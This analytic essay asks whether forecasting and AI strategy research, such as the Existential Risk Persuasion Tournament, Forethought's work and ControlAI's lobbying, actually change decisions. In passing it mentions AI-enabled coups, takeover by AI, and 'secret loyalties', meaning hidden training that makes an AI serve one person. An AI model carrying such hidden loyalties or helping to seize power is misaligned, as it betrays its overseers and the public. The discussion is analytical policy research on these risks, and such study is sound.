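Forecasting ought to be easier to evaluate than nuclear diplomacy, because it produces numbers with dates attached and its largest philanthropic supporter stated its goals. That supporter, Open Philanthropy, had made forecasting grants since 2015 and made forecasting a separate area of its work in 2024. One of its two ultimate goals for the area was for people responsible for high-stakes decisions to take good forecasts into account. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it continues to make its most important forecasting grants through other funds.

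Soon afterwards, Marcus Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, called for donors to go further and stop funding forecasting. He was addressing effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on forecasting, with no demonstrably better decisions to show for it on anything they cared about. Donors to other causes could point to hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity.

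Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year, so the opposite conclusion would have raised his status. He compared forecasting to blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, because in both cases enthusiasts started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve. He thought forecasting survived as part of the movement's culture. In his view, it feels productive because forecasters can be right where others are wrong, but moving the price of an AI question from 57% to 53% seldom helps anybody.

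Abramovitch also argued that if forecasts were very useful, organisations would spend most of their money on teams that answered important questions, whereas donors had mostly paid for platforms and software. The argument has some force, but applied strictly it would also imply that basic research isn't very useful, since governments rarely pay its full value. Some officials who would use forecasts also have no authority to pay for them. Forecasting does have some paying customers. The Swift Centre, which applies forecasting to its clients' decisions, replied that it earned most of its income from direct projects and had never received the millions Abramovitch had attributed to it. He accepted the correction, so his total is approximate.

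Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, research at American and British agencies, and grants at Coefficient Giving. He said that senior American national security officials had taken an interest in its tests of AI forecasters, that it had briefed the Congressional Budget Office and Britain's science and technology department, and that major reports for policymakers had cited its findings. He said he could not share many of the details because they were confidential.

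He conceded that the impact of forecasting research was "far from the dream" he had long had for it. He also said that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, that decision-makers needed more forecasts about the effects of particular policies, and that numerical forecasts were less useful without detailed research to explain them. He was uncertain whether the work would have enough impact in future, though he expected AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper.

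### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The example that outsiders can check most fully begins with a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risks. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the participants worked through four stages, first refining their own forecasts and then exchanging arguments in teams. The organisers offered prizes for written reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

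The organisers could not award prizes in 2022 for accuracy about 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions that resolve after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' forecasts best earned the highest scores. This gives people a reason to think carefully about a distant question, but it rewards them for knowing what others think. Superforecasters did better than experts at it only because they were better at predicting one another, which may just mean that they belong to a small social circle and talk a lot.

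| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000. The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

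Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when any embarrassing feedback is decades away. Participants also blamed slow replies to comments, which could take a week or more, and one would have liked to set up calls to explore disagreements. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

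This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that forecasts will persuade governments, though a minister may be easier to persuade than an AI specialist who has held a view for ten years. The tournament also hasn't yet shown whether the minister should believe the 3% or the 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks.

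How a question is asked can affect a forecast as much as who answers it. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a much smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities.

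The difference between a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI may not matter for some decisions. The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, according to Hadshar. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but they seem to have considered AI underfunded. In their final survey, they put nuclear risk first only when dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. A funder with a little extra money could therefore have taken the same advice from either group.

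### How the tournament influenced $25 million in grants

In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to design better tests of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. It wanted tasks that would take a professional several hours and would alarm a sceptic if AI could do them. It had closed the call by July 2024, after making $25 million in grants. Rosenberg says that the tournament partly inspired the call.

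Open Philanthropy's text supports him. It cites the tournament's finding that participants broadly agreed about how fast scores on existing benchmarks would rise, although they disagreed about the danger. A mathematics test cannot settle their dispute if both sides expect an AI system to pass it and neither would change its mind when that happened. The funder therefore looked for tests that might settle it. Open Philanthropy also thanks 13 outsiders for comments on a draft, including Ezra Karger, the institute's research director.

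The pattern of agreement influenced the funder, not any particular probability. Karger may also have influenced the decision in person, because running the tournament had made him someone worth consulting. That would fit the field-building model. But the same text gives other reasons for wanting new benchmarks: AI had just improved surprisingly fast, most existing tests consisted of self-contained questions, and many researchers had criticised them. Open Philanthropy might well have issued the call without the tournament.

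Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the tournament raised the chance of the call from 80% to 90%, and that the grants did 20% more good per dollar than whatever the funder would have paid for instead. The tournament's contribution was then worth

0.10 × 0.20 × $25 million = $0.5 million.

A claim to have "influenced $25 million" would sound 50 times larger than a contribution of $0.5 million. If the grants did 20% less good than the alternative, the contribution would be minus $0.5 million. This is plausible because developers can also use a test of what AI agents can do as a target for improving them. A critic objected that at least two grants went to professors who were building such agents. Open Philanthropy had considered this risk beforehand and decided that the benefits outweighed it.

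Open Philanthropy also gave the institute $100,000 under this call to work on a benchmark of how well language models forecast. The sum is small compared with the total, but the organisation that claims to have inspired the programme also received money from it.

### Private advice and how to judge it

The other cases are harder to assess because the evidence is private. Rosenberg's institute has shown case studies of its influence mainly to its own funders and asked them to judge their value. This is better than no scrutiny, but funders who approved a grant have some interest in finding that it worked.

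Abramovitch warned Rosenberg that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they will overrate its usefulness. This is a reason to want outside evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is false. It applies just as much to AI strategists, who also depend on grants. Many of the people with direct knowledge of how a ministry or company used a forecast will have some stake in the matter, so excluding them all would discard much of the firsthand evidence.

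Even if the institute's work did influence AI companies, the influence might have been harmful. One reader thought that informing the companies' scaling policies was no achievement, because the policies were poor or companies ignored them for profit. The reader added that the institute's advice might have weakened those policies, since the superforecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction from all causes at only 1%. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them, where superforecasters and specialists had so far tended to agree. This answers the worry about extinction forecasts, but it doesn't establish whether any company adopted a stricter safeguard than it otherwise would have.

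The verdict also depends on what else the money could have funded. Abramovitch mentioned malaria prevention, whose results people can count. Rosenberg preferred to compare his institute with organizations whose influence is also diffuse, such as think tanks and groups like Epoch AI that publish measurements for general use. Another commenter noticed that nearly all his good examples concerned AI and concluded that the institute should compete with other AI safety projects, which would set a higher standard. Rosenberg broadly agreed. Evidence about forecasting alone would not persuade a donor who prefers malaria nets to all AI safety work, because that donor's objection applies to the whole field.

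Whether forecasting changes decisions also depends on which work counts as forecasting. One reader asked why detailed scenarios and long reports on timelines shouldn't count, since they had plainly moved the debate. Abramovitch had mainly criticized tournaments and markets, in which many people each spend a little time on a precise question. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* largely agreed with him about these, and preferred work whose main value lies in new ways of thinking about a problem. People who judge forecasting by the careers that changed because of timelines will rate it more highly than people who judge it by market prices, though neither group has yet shown that those careers changed for the better.

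### Why good forecasts go unused

The founder of two forecasting companies has sold forecasting services since 2006 to more than 150 firms, government agencies and think tanks. By his account, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, and never because the predictions weren't accurate enough. Managers ignored strikingly accurate forecasts of late product launches and overspent budgets because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. His claim about accuracy deserves some caution because he sells these services, but he has no commercial reason to claim falsely that clients ignored the forecasts.

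A former British Treasury official describes similar obstacles. Some ministers he worked with could not read a graph properly, and their staff would probably have sent back a submission containing a bare percentage as too technical. Senior officials often didn't know which risks to ask about, so precise answers to questions other people had chosen were of little use to them.

Researchers had noticed part of this problem before the tournament began. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk. At a conference in June 2026, Karger recommended starting from questions policymakers care about instead of from the academic literature (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). This is close to Abramovitch's complaint, but Karger wants to reform the work, while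 Abramovitch wants donors to stop funding it.

Writing numbers down can also expose disagreements. At the same conference, Tetlock observed that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Two officials who both use the phrase may think they agree. If they write down figures that are 40 points apart, they can discuss the difference before making a decision. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, himself a superforecaster, investigated a grant to set up forecasting at a security think tank. Nearly everyone he interviewed valued the process for reasons like this and treated accurate forecasts almost as a side effect. He knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%.

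The Swift Centre's director argues, roughly, that donors should pay less for small gains in forecasting accuracy and more for people who work alongside officials, a change that would suit his organisation. He also thinks forecasting has probably received too much money overall, most of it misspent on platforms and research.

Forecasts change decisions more clearly in experimental economics. Before running an experiment, a researcher has to decide how many participants to recruit, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. If she hopes that a training course will raise employment by ten percentage points but her colleagues forecast five, she can recruit more people or drop the study rather than waste money on one too small to detect the effect. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for such forecasts, says she would no longer run an experiment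 without them.

Abramovitch suspected that asking three clever people would work as well as using a forecasting platform. Vivalt answered that asking a few people is also forecasting, and that averaging as few as five forecasts brings much of the gain in accuracy. They disagree less in practice than it seems, because if five forecasts are nearly enough, a funder can get them by sending a few emails, and an expensive platform needs further justification.

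### Forethought's claims of influence

Forethought, which does strategy research, says on its fundraising page, *Donate*, that its research has "fed into AI companies' plans", shaped 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems and helped bring about an investment fund focused on safety. It repeats these claims on Manifund, a site where donors discuss grants in public, and reports there that it raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months.

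Forethought's claim about influencing companies' plans is more modest in detail than in summary. In detail, it says that it is advising staff at leading AI companies about some of the risks it has identified, such as a small group using AI to seize power. Staff may welcome this advice but fail to persuade their company to follow it. A stronger sign of influence would be a company document that adopts a specific proposal, such as a check for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve one person. For the investment fund, the summary makes the weaker claim. It says that the research "helped to catalyze" the fund, while the longer list says that the research led to its creation. Geoff Ralston, who founded the fund, could say which is more accurate.

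Forethought makes a more specific claim about 80,000 Hours. It says 80,000 Hours told it that its research was one of the main influences on a new ranking, in which extreme concentration of power comes second. 80,000 Hours could publicly contradict this if it were wrong. The ranking matters because people use it to choose careers. But Will MacAskill, one of Forethought's leaders, also co-founded 80,000 Hours, so the influence is between closely connected organisations. The claim also doesn't show that any reader changed jobs because of the new ranking, or that the new job did more good than the old one.

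The Manifund page also has comments from people outside the organisation. The safety researcher Ethan Perez wrote that Forethought's work was among the biggest influences on his own, and had raised several areas of research that he and some of his collaborators hadn't considered or prioritised. This is better evidence than download or podcast view counts, because Perez is describing his own decisions under his own name. Neel Nanda, who approved a grant, thought the work on AI-enabled coups had been somewhat influential and that important people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind rated Forethought highly. He admitted that he hadn't engaged much with the research himself and was relying on people he respected.

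A more critical commenter asked what independently verifiable outcome would show that the research was working, and what finding would make Forethought abandon a major part of its agenda. The commenter's example was Forethought's paper on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. The answer depends on how much progress each increase in research effort brings. Above a certain threshold, each improvement speeds up the next, and below it progress slows. For computer vision, the estimates ran from 0.8 to 2.4, a range that includes the threshold. A paper like that can still help someone decide whether to take the possibility seriously, but its influence would not show that its conclusion was right.

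Forethought defends its approach partly by arguing that early work on AI risk by Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and a few others did a great deal to bring about the present field. This is true, and it shows that strategic ideas can have large effects. But these examples are weak evidence of how much such research usually achieves, because people remember the successes. They are consistent with one group in five having that kind of influence or only one in 200, and a funder should be much keener in the first case.

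### What better evidence would look like

A commenter in *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* asked what metric or threshold would show enough impact to justify the funding. Without one, defenders and critics can argue indefinitely by naming another influence or asking for another outcome. Evidence of impact would be more useful if funders and researchers planned how to collect it before the research began.

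As a first step, a grantmaker could write down what she intends to do before reading a study and what finding would change her mind, then record what she did afterwards. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers already predict how their grants will turn out, so this would add little work. The founder with 150 clients wants leaders to commit in advance to how a forecast will change a decision. For example, a funder might agree to open a training programme only if the estimated chance of short timelines fell below 50%.

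Research that changes a decision may make it worse. Suppose a study leads a foundation to replace ten grants. If seven of the new grants do better than the old ones would have and three do worse by the same amount, the net benefit equals that of four good replacements. To measure this, someone has to estimate how the abandoned grants would have done, preferably without knowing which grant in each pair the foundation chose.

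Named users such as Perez help because other people can question them. Where the work is secret, an outside examiner could question the users privately. The researchers would give the examiner a full list of the projects they had expected to matter, including the failures, and the examiner would publish only totals, such as "of 12 projects, officials confirmed that four changed a decision". Vivalt has made a similar but smaller offer, to describe one case privately to an independent observer. Publishing totals would reveal no secrets and would show how many projects failed, which lists of successes leave out.

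Researchers need comparison cases to find out what would have happened without the advice. If four AI companies tightened their safeguards against biological weapons in the same year and only one had taken advice from forecasters, the advice probably made little difference. A randomised trial would be more reliable, and Vivalt is planning one on how forecasts affect decisions in practice. In a simple trial of this kind, officials would receive forecasts for a randomly chosen half of a set of similar decisions and none for the rest.

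Such a trial needs many decisions. Suppose officials revise their first choice in 20% of cases without a forecast and 30% with one. With 100 decisions in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.061,

or about six percentage points. The 95% margin of error is then about 12 points either way, so a real ten-point effect could easily look like chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 290 decisions in each group. A large foundation could collect that many from its grant applications over a few years. No one could collect 580 treaties on AI, so for the largest decisions evaluators will have to rely on interviews and documents, as historians of 1946 do.

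For ordinary spending decisions, trials could replace some of the guesswork in the dispute over the value of forecasts. Vivalt was confident that organisations with some interest in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, though she expected most of them to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending, or $1 billion, they would need to make it about 1.6% more effective to cover the $15.9 million that Coefficient Giving's fund granted in 2025. A 5% improvement would be worth $50 million, and a 0.5% improvement only $5 million. Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a small percentage by a very large number, with good reason when both are guesses. But an organisation can look up which of its programmes used a forecast, and a trial can estimate how much the forecast helped.

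Testing the field-building model would take longer. A fellowship that accepts 20 of its 200 applicants could keep in touch with the 20 it narrowly rejected, then compare how many in each group were advising a government or an AI company five years later. Since the two groups started out similar, a large difference would suggest that the fellowship had helped. The evaluators would also have to ask the people who received the advice what it had changed, or they might count someone like Groves as a success.

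## Whether to keep researching when time is short and AI can help

A study that followed research fellows for five years would finish too late to help anyone who expects AI to replace human researchers during 2027. Much strategy research has the same problem. People who think time is short have to decide which questions are still worth studying, which to leave for AI, and whether some researchers should do something else.

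### Dickens's case against direct research

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), Michael Dickens considered the dangers that would remain even if people solved alignment. AI systems might be able to suffer. A malevolent group might use obedient AI to take power permanently. People might gradually lose influence as AI took over their roles, or build a superintelligence that acts on mistaken ethics. Dickens also listed misuse, permanent mass unemployment, the treatment of animals, and conflicts that cause vast suffering.

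The usual response is to write a research agenda and pay people to work through it. Dickens thinks this will fail if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Researchers on these problems can't tell how much progress they are making or how much work is left, and some comparable problems in philosophy have seen little progress in 300 years. Most projects also address only one problem, but getting any of the problems wrong could be catastrophic. Researchers might get lucky and solve one in time, but Dickens thinks they are extremely unlikely to solve them all.

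How much this counts against a single project depends on how the problems combine. Suppose there are eight, and people have an independent 50% chance of solving each in time. The table gives the expected share of the future's possible value, first if any one failure destroys all of it and then if each failure removes an eighth.

| What research achieves | One failure ruins everything | Each failure costs an eighth |
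|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | 50% |
| Raises the chance for one problem to 60% | 0.5% | 51.25% |
| Raises the chance for all eight to 60% | 1.7% | 60% |

If one failure ruins everything, a good project on a single problem adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the losses add up, the same project adds 1.25 percentage points, which could easily justify its cost. Which case applies probably depends on the problem, since a permanent dictatorship could ruin nearly everything while mass unemployment might leave much of the future intact. In both cases, a measure that helps with all eight problems does far more good, and Dickens looked for measures of that kind.

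Some readers of *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* doubted that the problems were so intractable. One commenter on the LessWrong copy thought most were solvable, except moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare. The commenter saw getting AI to care about animals, for instance, as more a matter of governance. Another reader pointed out that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists, but none had. Slow progress may partly reflect how little anyone has spent.

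### Four alternatives

Dickens's first alternative is research on which approach to take, which he calls meta-research. It is strategy research by any of the broader definitions, and his own essay is an example. He thinks the value of meta-research falls quickly, because people eventually have to choose an approach and follow it.

He also considers pausing AI development until people know how to solve the remaining problems. AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but he thinks they mostly ignore the other problems, which strengthens the case for a pause. But most people don't care much about AI welfare or wild animals either, so they might waste the extra time, and an aligned superintelligence might do better.

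Another possibility is to build AI of roughly human ability, use it to work on the problems, and stop before building superintelligence. This still requires a pause, which would have to begin before AI research accelerated out of control. Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so by default the help would come too late.

Finally, people could try to build a superintelligence that solves the problems itself. Dickens had four worries about this:

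- An AI could know what is right and not do it. Moral philosophers nearly all think factory farming is wrong, and it continues.
- Trainers can't easily judge philosophical work. Experts can tell Kant from an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether Kant was better than Hume.
- He knew of nobody working on the project full-time.
- AI companies would have to adopt the results, which would be difficult if they required a very different method of training.

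On balance Dickens favoured a pause. He doubted that people could achieve one or that it would help, but he doubted the other options more. In a follow-up, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, he explains why people can't simply build an aligned superintelligence and then ask it for answers. If its values are fixed, its makers must get the ethics right beforehand. If it is corrigible, meaning it lets its owners change its goals, they can take their time over ethics, but whoever controls it first could use it to seize power.

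### Objections to the argument

The forum user calebp replied that AI with human-level ability could also solve the problems that people could solve. Very powerful AI might be worse at philosophy than at tasks that are easier to check, but would almost by definition still be better at it than people are now. This weakens the worry that AI could never do the work, but it doesn't address the worry about timing, because even if AI is certain to become good at philosophy, that may happen a year after it has helped someone build a superintelligence.

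A more radical objection is that the remaining problems are political, not theoretical. Suppose a superintelligence does whatever its owner would want after full reflection. If the owner cares about animals, so will the AI, and the same applies to every other item on Dickens's list. What remains is a political struggle over who will control the AI when it is switched on. Dickens found this reasoning fairly plausible but saw practically no chance that good people would win such a struggle. If the objection and Dickens's estimate are both right, philosophers can do little about the main danger, and the work falls to people who can influence governments and companies.

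Tax Geek, a researcher on one of the listed problems, agreed with most of the essay. They could see some ways to reduce the concentration of power but had no idea what one person could do to bring about a global pause. Dickens compares whole approaches, but a person has to choose between the things they are able to do. Even if a pause were the best approach for the world, working on one could be a poor choice of job for an economist with no political contacts.

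Inexperience may be less of an obstacle to lobbying than it seems. A volunteer from Arizona with no background in machine learning wrote that a state legislator had introduced an AI transparency bill at the volunteer's request, and that a member of Congress had privately come to support a ban on superintelligence. The volunteer thought lobbying for a pause was the only way to find out whether one was feasible.

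People who want a pause also disagree about when it should start. One commenter wanted to prepare now but begin the pause once AI could greatly speed up work on the remaining problems. Suppose governments would tolerate a two-year pause at any time, and AI will later make this research five times faster. A later pause would then provide ten years' worth of work instead of two, so waiting is better if the chance of getting the pause later is more than a fifth of the chance of getting it now. But AI would have to speed up work on ethics and politics fivefold, not just programming, and people who wait too long may lose the chance to pause.

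### Whether advocates and organisers are scarcer than researchers

People who run AI safety training programmes argued in 2026 that one of the field's largest shortages was of generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. They counted about seven non-research fellowships, which take some 300 fellows a year, and more than 20 research fellowships, which take at least 2,000. They said a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often draw hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who meet the core requirements.

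They had a reason to stress the shortage, because they were advertising a new programme for generalists. A job that is hard to fill does not necessarily do the most good, and they did not claim that generalists achieve more than researchers. But they thought it plausible that AI would take over safety research sooner than most other work. If so, a student who can do either job has a further reason to learn to run an organisation.

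Charbel Raphael, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, makes a stronger claim in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He cites a 2025 estimate that AI governance in the United States employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. His organisation does advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

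His main reason is that governments and companies don't use the ideas they already have. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder to build a dangerous virus. The proposal is old and fairly cheap, but the United States still doesn't require it. He also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks about 40 known and not very difficult measures would remove much of the danger from misaligned AI, but now expects companies to carry out far fewer of them.

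If companies adopt 10% of 40 equally good measures, researchers who find one more add 0.1 adopted measures on average, while advocates who raise the adoption rate to 11% add 0.4. Research adds more where nobody knows what to ask for, because raising the adoption rate achieves nothing if there are no measures to adopt. Charbel Raphael accepts this and gives digital sentience as an example of a question that needs more research. Dickens's list contains both kinds of problem, since people already have proposals for preventing misuse but few for AI welfare.

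The advocacy group ControlAI has tested telling politicians plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, explains that he designed the plan after many policy experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. Most of the lawmakers his group met had never heard of the risk. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation.

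*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, compared the outreach with eight other British campaigns. Both writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. By May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters, and about half of the politicians who had not backed it before a meeting signed up afterwards.

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time taken | Staff working on parliament |
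|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (superintelligence) | 125 | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | About 5½ years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | About 12 months | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3½ years | 10–20 |

ControlAI gained about 94 signatures a year, roughly twice as many as Zero Hour, even though it started with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject. The Big Ask gained about 118 a year with a much larger staff. But signatures are only a means to legislation. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI's campaign had not yet produced a law.

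A critic of Alfour's post noted that only 35 of the 112 supporters sat in the 650-member House of Commons. The critic looked up five of them and found that only one had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. Another reader distinguished between signing a vague statement and passing a law that costs companies a lot of money. Better evidence came in March 2026, when 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Lgonza and the co-author count this among the campaign's results, though the Commons had not yet considered the amendment when they wrote.

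Advocates also disagree about what a meeting achieves. Alfour calls persuasion the easiest step, because lawmakers naturally care about staying alive. Charbel Raphael expects almost nothing from a single meeting. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He thinks officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people. If he is right, a politician who signs after one meeting has probably changed priorities less than the signature suggests.

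Even so, ControlAI learned that many politicians would sign a statement about extinction, which experts reasoning in advance had got wrong. It can't learn in the same way whether the regulation it wants would help. Charbel Raphael would fund research that could prove his own strategy wrong, for example on whether a takeover by people using AI would be worse than a takeover by AI. If a takeover by people would be worse, a law that put all advanced AI under one government could do more harm than good, however well advocates promoted it.

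### Forethought's plan to automate macrostrategy

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (March 2026) proposes using AI to do macrostrategy. AI might design institutions for digital beings, look for risks in new technologies, or come up with ideas as novel as acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by reasoning about one another. Forethought expects AI to learn this kind of work late, but thinks people could make that happen three to six months sooner.

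A few months could matter a great deal if AI progress becomes very fast. Suppose AI takes over AI research in January, becomes good at strategy in September and reaches superintelligence in December. Decision-makers would have three months of strategic help before superintelligence, or seven if AI became good at strategy in May instead. Forethought wants a plan for increasing the output of macrostrategy research a hundredfold. At that rate, three months would produce as much research as 25 years at today's pace, though nobody could read it all, and insight might not grow in proportion to the number of reports.

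The proposal only partly answers Dickens, who expects AI to become good at AI research before it is good at philosophy. Forethought agrees that strategic judgement will lag and proposes to shorten the gap, but in the example AI research still has a four-month head start. Whether seven months would be enough depends on how hard the problems are, and Dickens thinks they are very hard. The proposal would be more useful combined with a pause or a slowdown.

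To prepare, Forethought suggests asking AI companies for early access to their best models, reserving computing power, and training people to manage large numbers of AI researchers. It also wants decision-makers to say in advance that they would take good AI advice seriously. Running the models might require far more than $100 million, many times what Forethought raises in a year. Work that can start now includes building better research tools, benchmarks for strategic reasoning, and examples that models could learn from.

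Those examples are scarce because strategic questions rarely have checkable answers. A company can train a model to program by running its code and rewarding whatever passes the tests, but there is no such test for a proposal about the rights of digital minds. Companies also train models on human ratings, but few people have good strategic judgement, so typical raters may reward the wrong things. The training text also contains few examples of excellent macrostrategy. Forethought warns that a benchmark would have to distinguish good reasoning from flattery and from a habit of avoiding conclusions people find shocking.

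### Rating arguments when nobody knows the answer

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to work around the lack of known answers. They were interested in questions that people can make progress on by arguing, even though there is no way to look up the answer and no agreed method for finding it. For example, experts may never agree on whether utilitarianism is correct, but they can often agree that a particular objection to it is weak.

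The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, AI safety and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, nearly two-thirds of them by Cooper. The raters scored how central the criticised point was, how badly the critique damaged it, and whether the critique was correct, clear and free of irrelevant material. They also gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1.

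One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three people who rated this critique gave it between 0 and 0.05, because that premise only reports what she believes. A better critique, which scored at least 0.95, is that the problem lies in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Claude Opus 4 gave the weak critique 0.9 after a long explanation that repeated the critique's mistake.

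To compare models, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same text and checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as Cooper. If it didn't, its penalty was the difference between her two scores, so ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one brought a much larger penalty than reversing two similar ones. Random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model tested, had 0.080, and more capable models generally did better.

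Reasoning at length before answering hardly helped. Claude Opus 4.1's penalty fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both changes well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guessed that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check answers, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy. That fits Forethought's explanation of why strategic judgement lags.

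The human ratings were fairly consistent. On 209 critiques that Oesterheld also rated, his scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on a combined measure, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. In a separate test, raters discussed 52 critiques for seven or eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. This supports the idea that people can judge an argument without first settling the question, though other raters might have agreed less.

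Models may have scored well partly by recognising the style of critiques rather than judging their quality, because critiques written by AI were disproportionately weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. The gap between GPT-5 and the experts was already small, and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may have closed it.

The dataset partly addresses Dickens's worry about Kant and Hume. Experts could reliably tell a good objection from a bad one, and trainers could use their judgments. But finding the flaw in a three-line argument is much easier than judging a new moral theory, and a model that recognises good critiques may not be able to write a good plan.

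Forethought thinks training would need dozens of times more ratings. Rating a short example takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, 36 times as many ratings would take roughly 8,700 hours, or about five years of one person's full-time work. Even a fairly small foundation could pay for that, but finding enough people with good judgement would be harder.

### How good AI is at forecasting

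AI has improved quickly at forecasting. In the summer 2026 results that Wilson reported, the best AI systems nearly matched professional forecasters, who had been far ahead a year earlier. Forecasting questions about the next few months are soon answered, so developers can tell whether a change to their system helped, an advantage that strategists lack.

Developers can improve a forecasting system by building better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it search for evidence and combine several attempts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that the top five systems with scaffolding in a late-2025 tournament beat the same models without it by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding was equivalent to roughly nine months of progress. Forethought hopes to gain three to six months in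 macrostrategy, which looks modest by comparison, but the forecasting systems' developers had scores to guide them.

### What would remain scarce

If good forecasts become very easy to produce, strategists could ask for thousands of them. Forethought would like someone to build a platform that forecasts the likely results of different actions, so that people could compare their options. Choosing the questions and devising the options might then become the bottleneck. This is a guess based on forecasting contests, where forecasters are given the questions and don't have to propose policies.

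AI may soon take over devising options from people, since it can already produce ideas in bulk. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 policy ideas, and one in 100 is excellent. An AI judge approves nine of the ten excellent ideas, but also 5% of the other 990. Of the roughly 58 ideas it approves, fewer than one in six would be excellent. Writing another 1,000 ideas wouldn't improve that proportion. If the judge approved only 1% of the ideas that weren't excellent, the proportion would rise to nearly half, so improving the judge would help more than generating more ideas.

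Charbel Raphael expects a different shortage, that of agreement between people. He thinks AI will become good at finding ideas and excellent at forecasting, but won't by default help people reach agreement faster. He points out that successful forecasters have already raised the alarm about AI and that few people in power have responded. Similarly, two governments could have an accurate forecast of how a treaty would work and still not trust each other enough to sign it.

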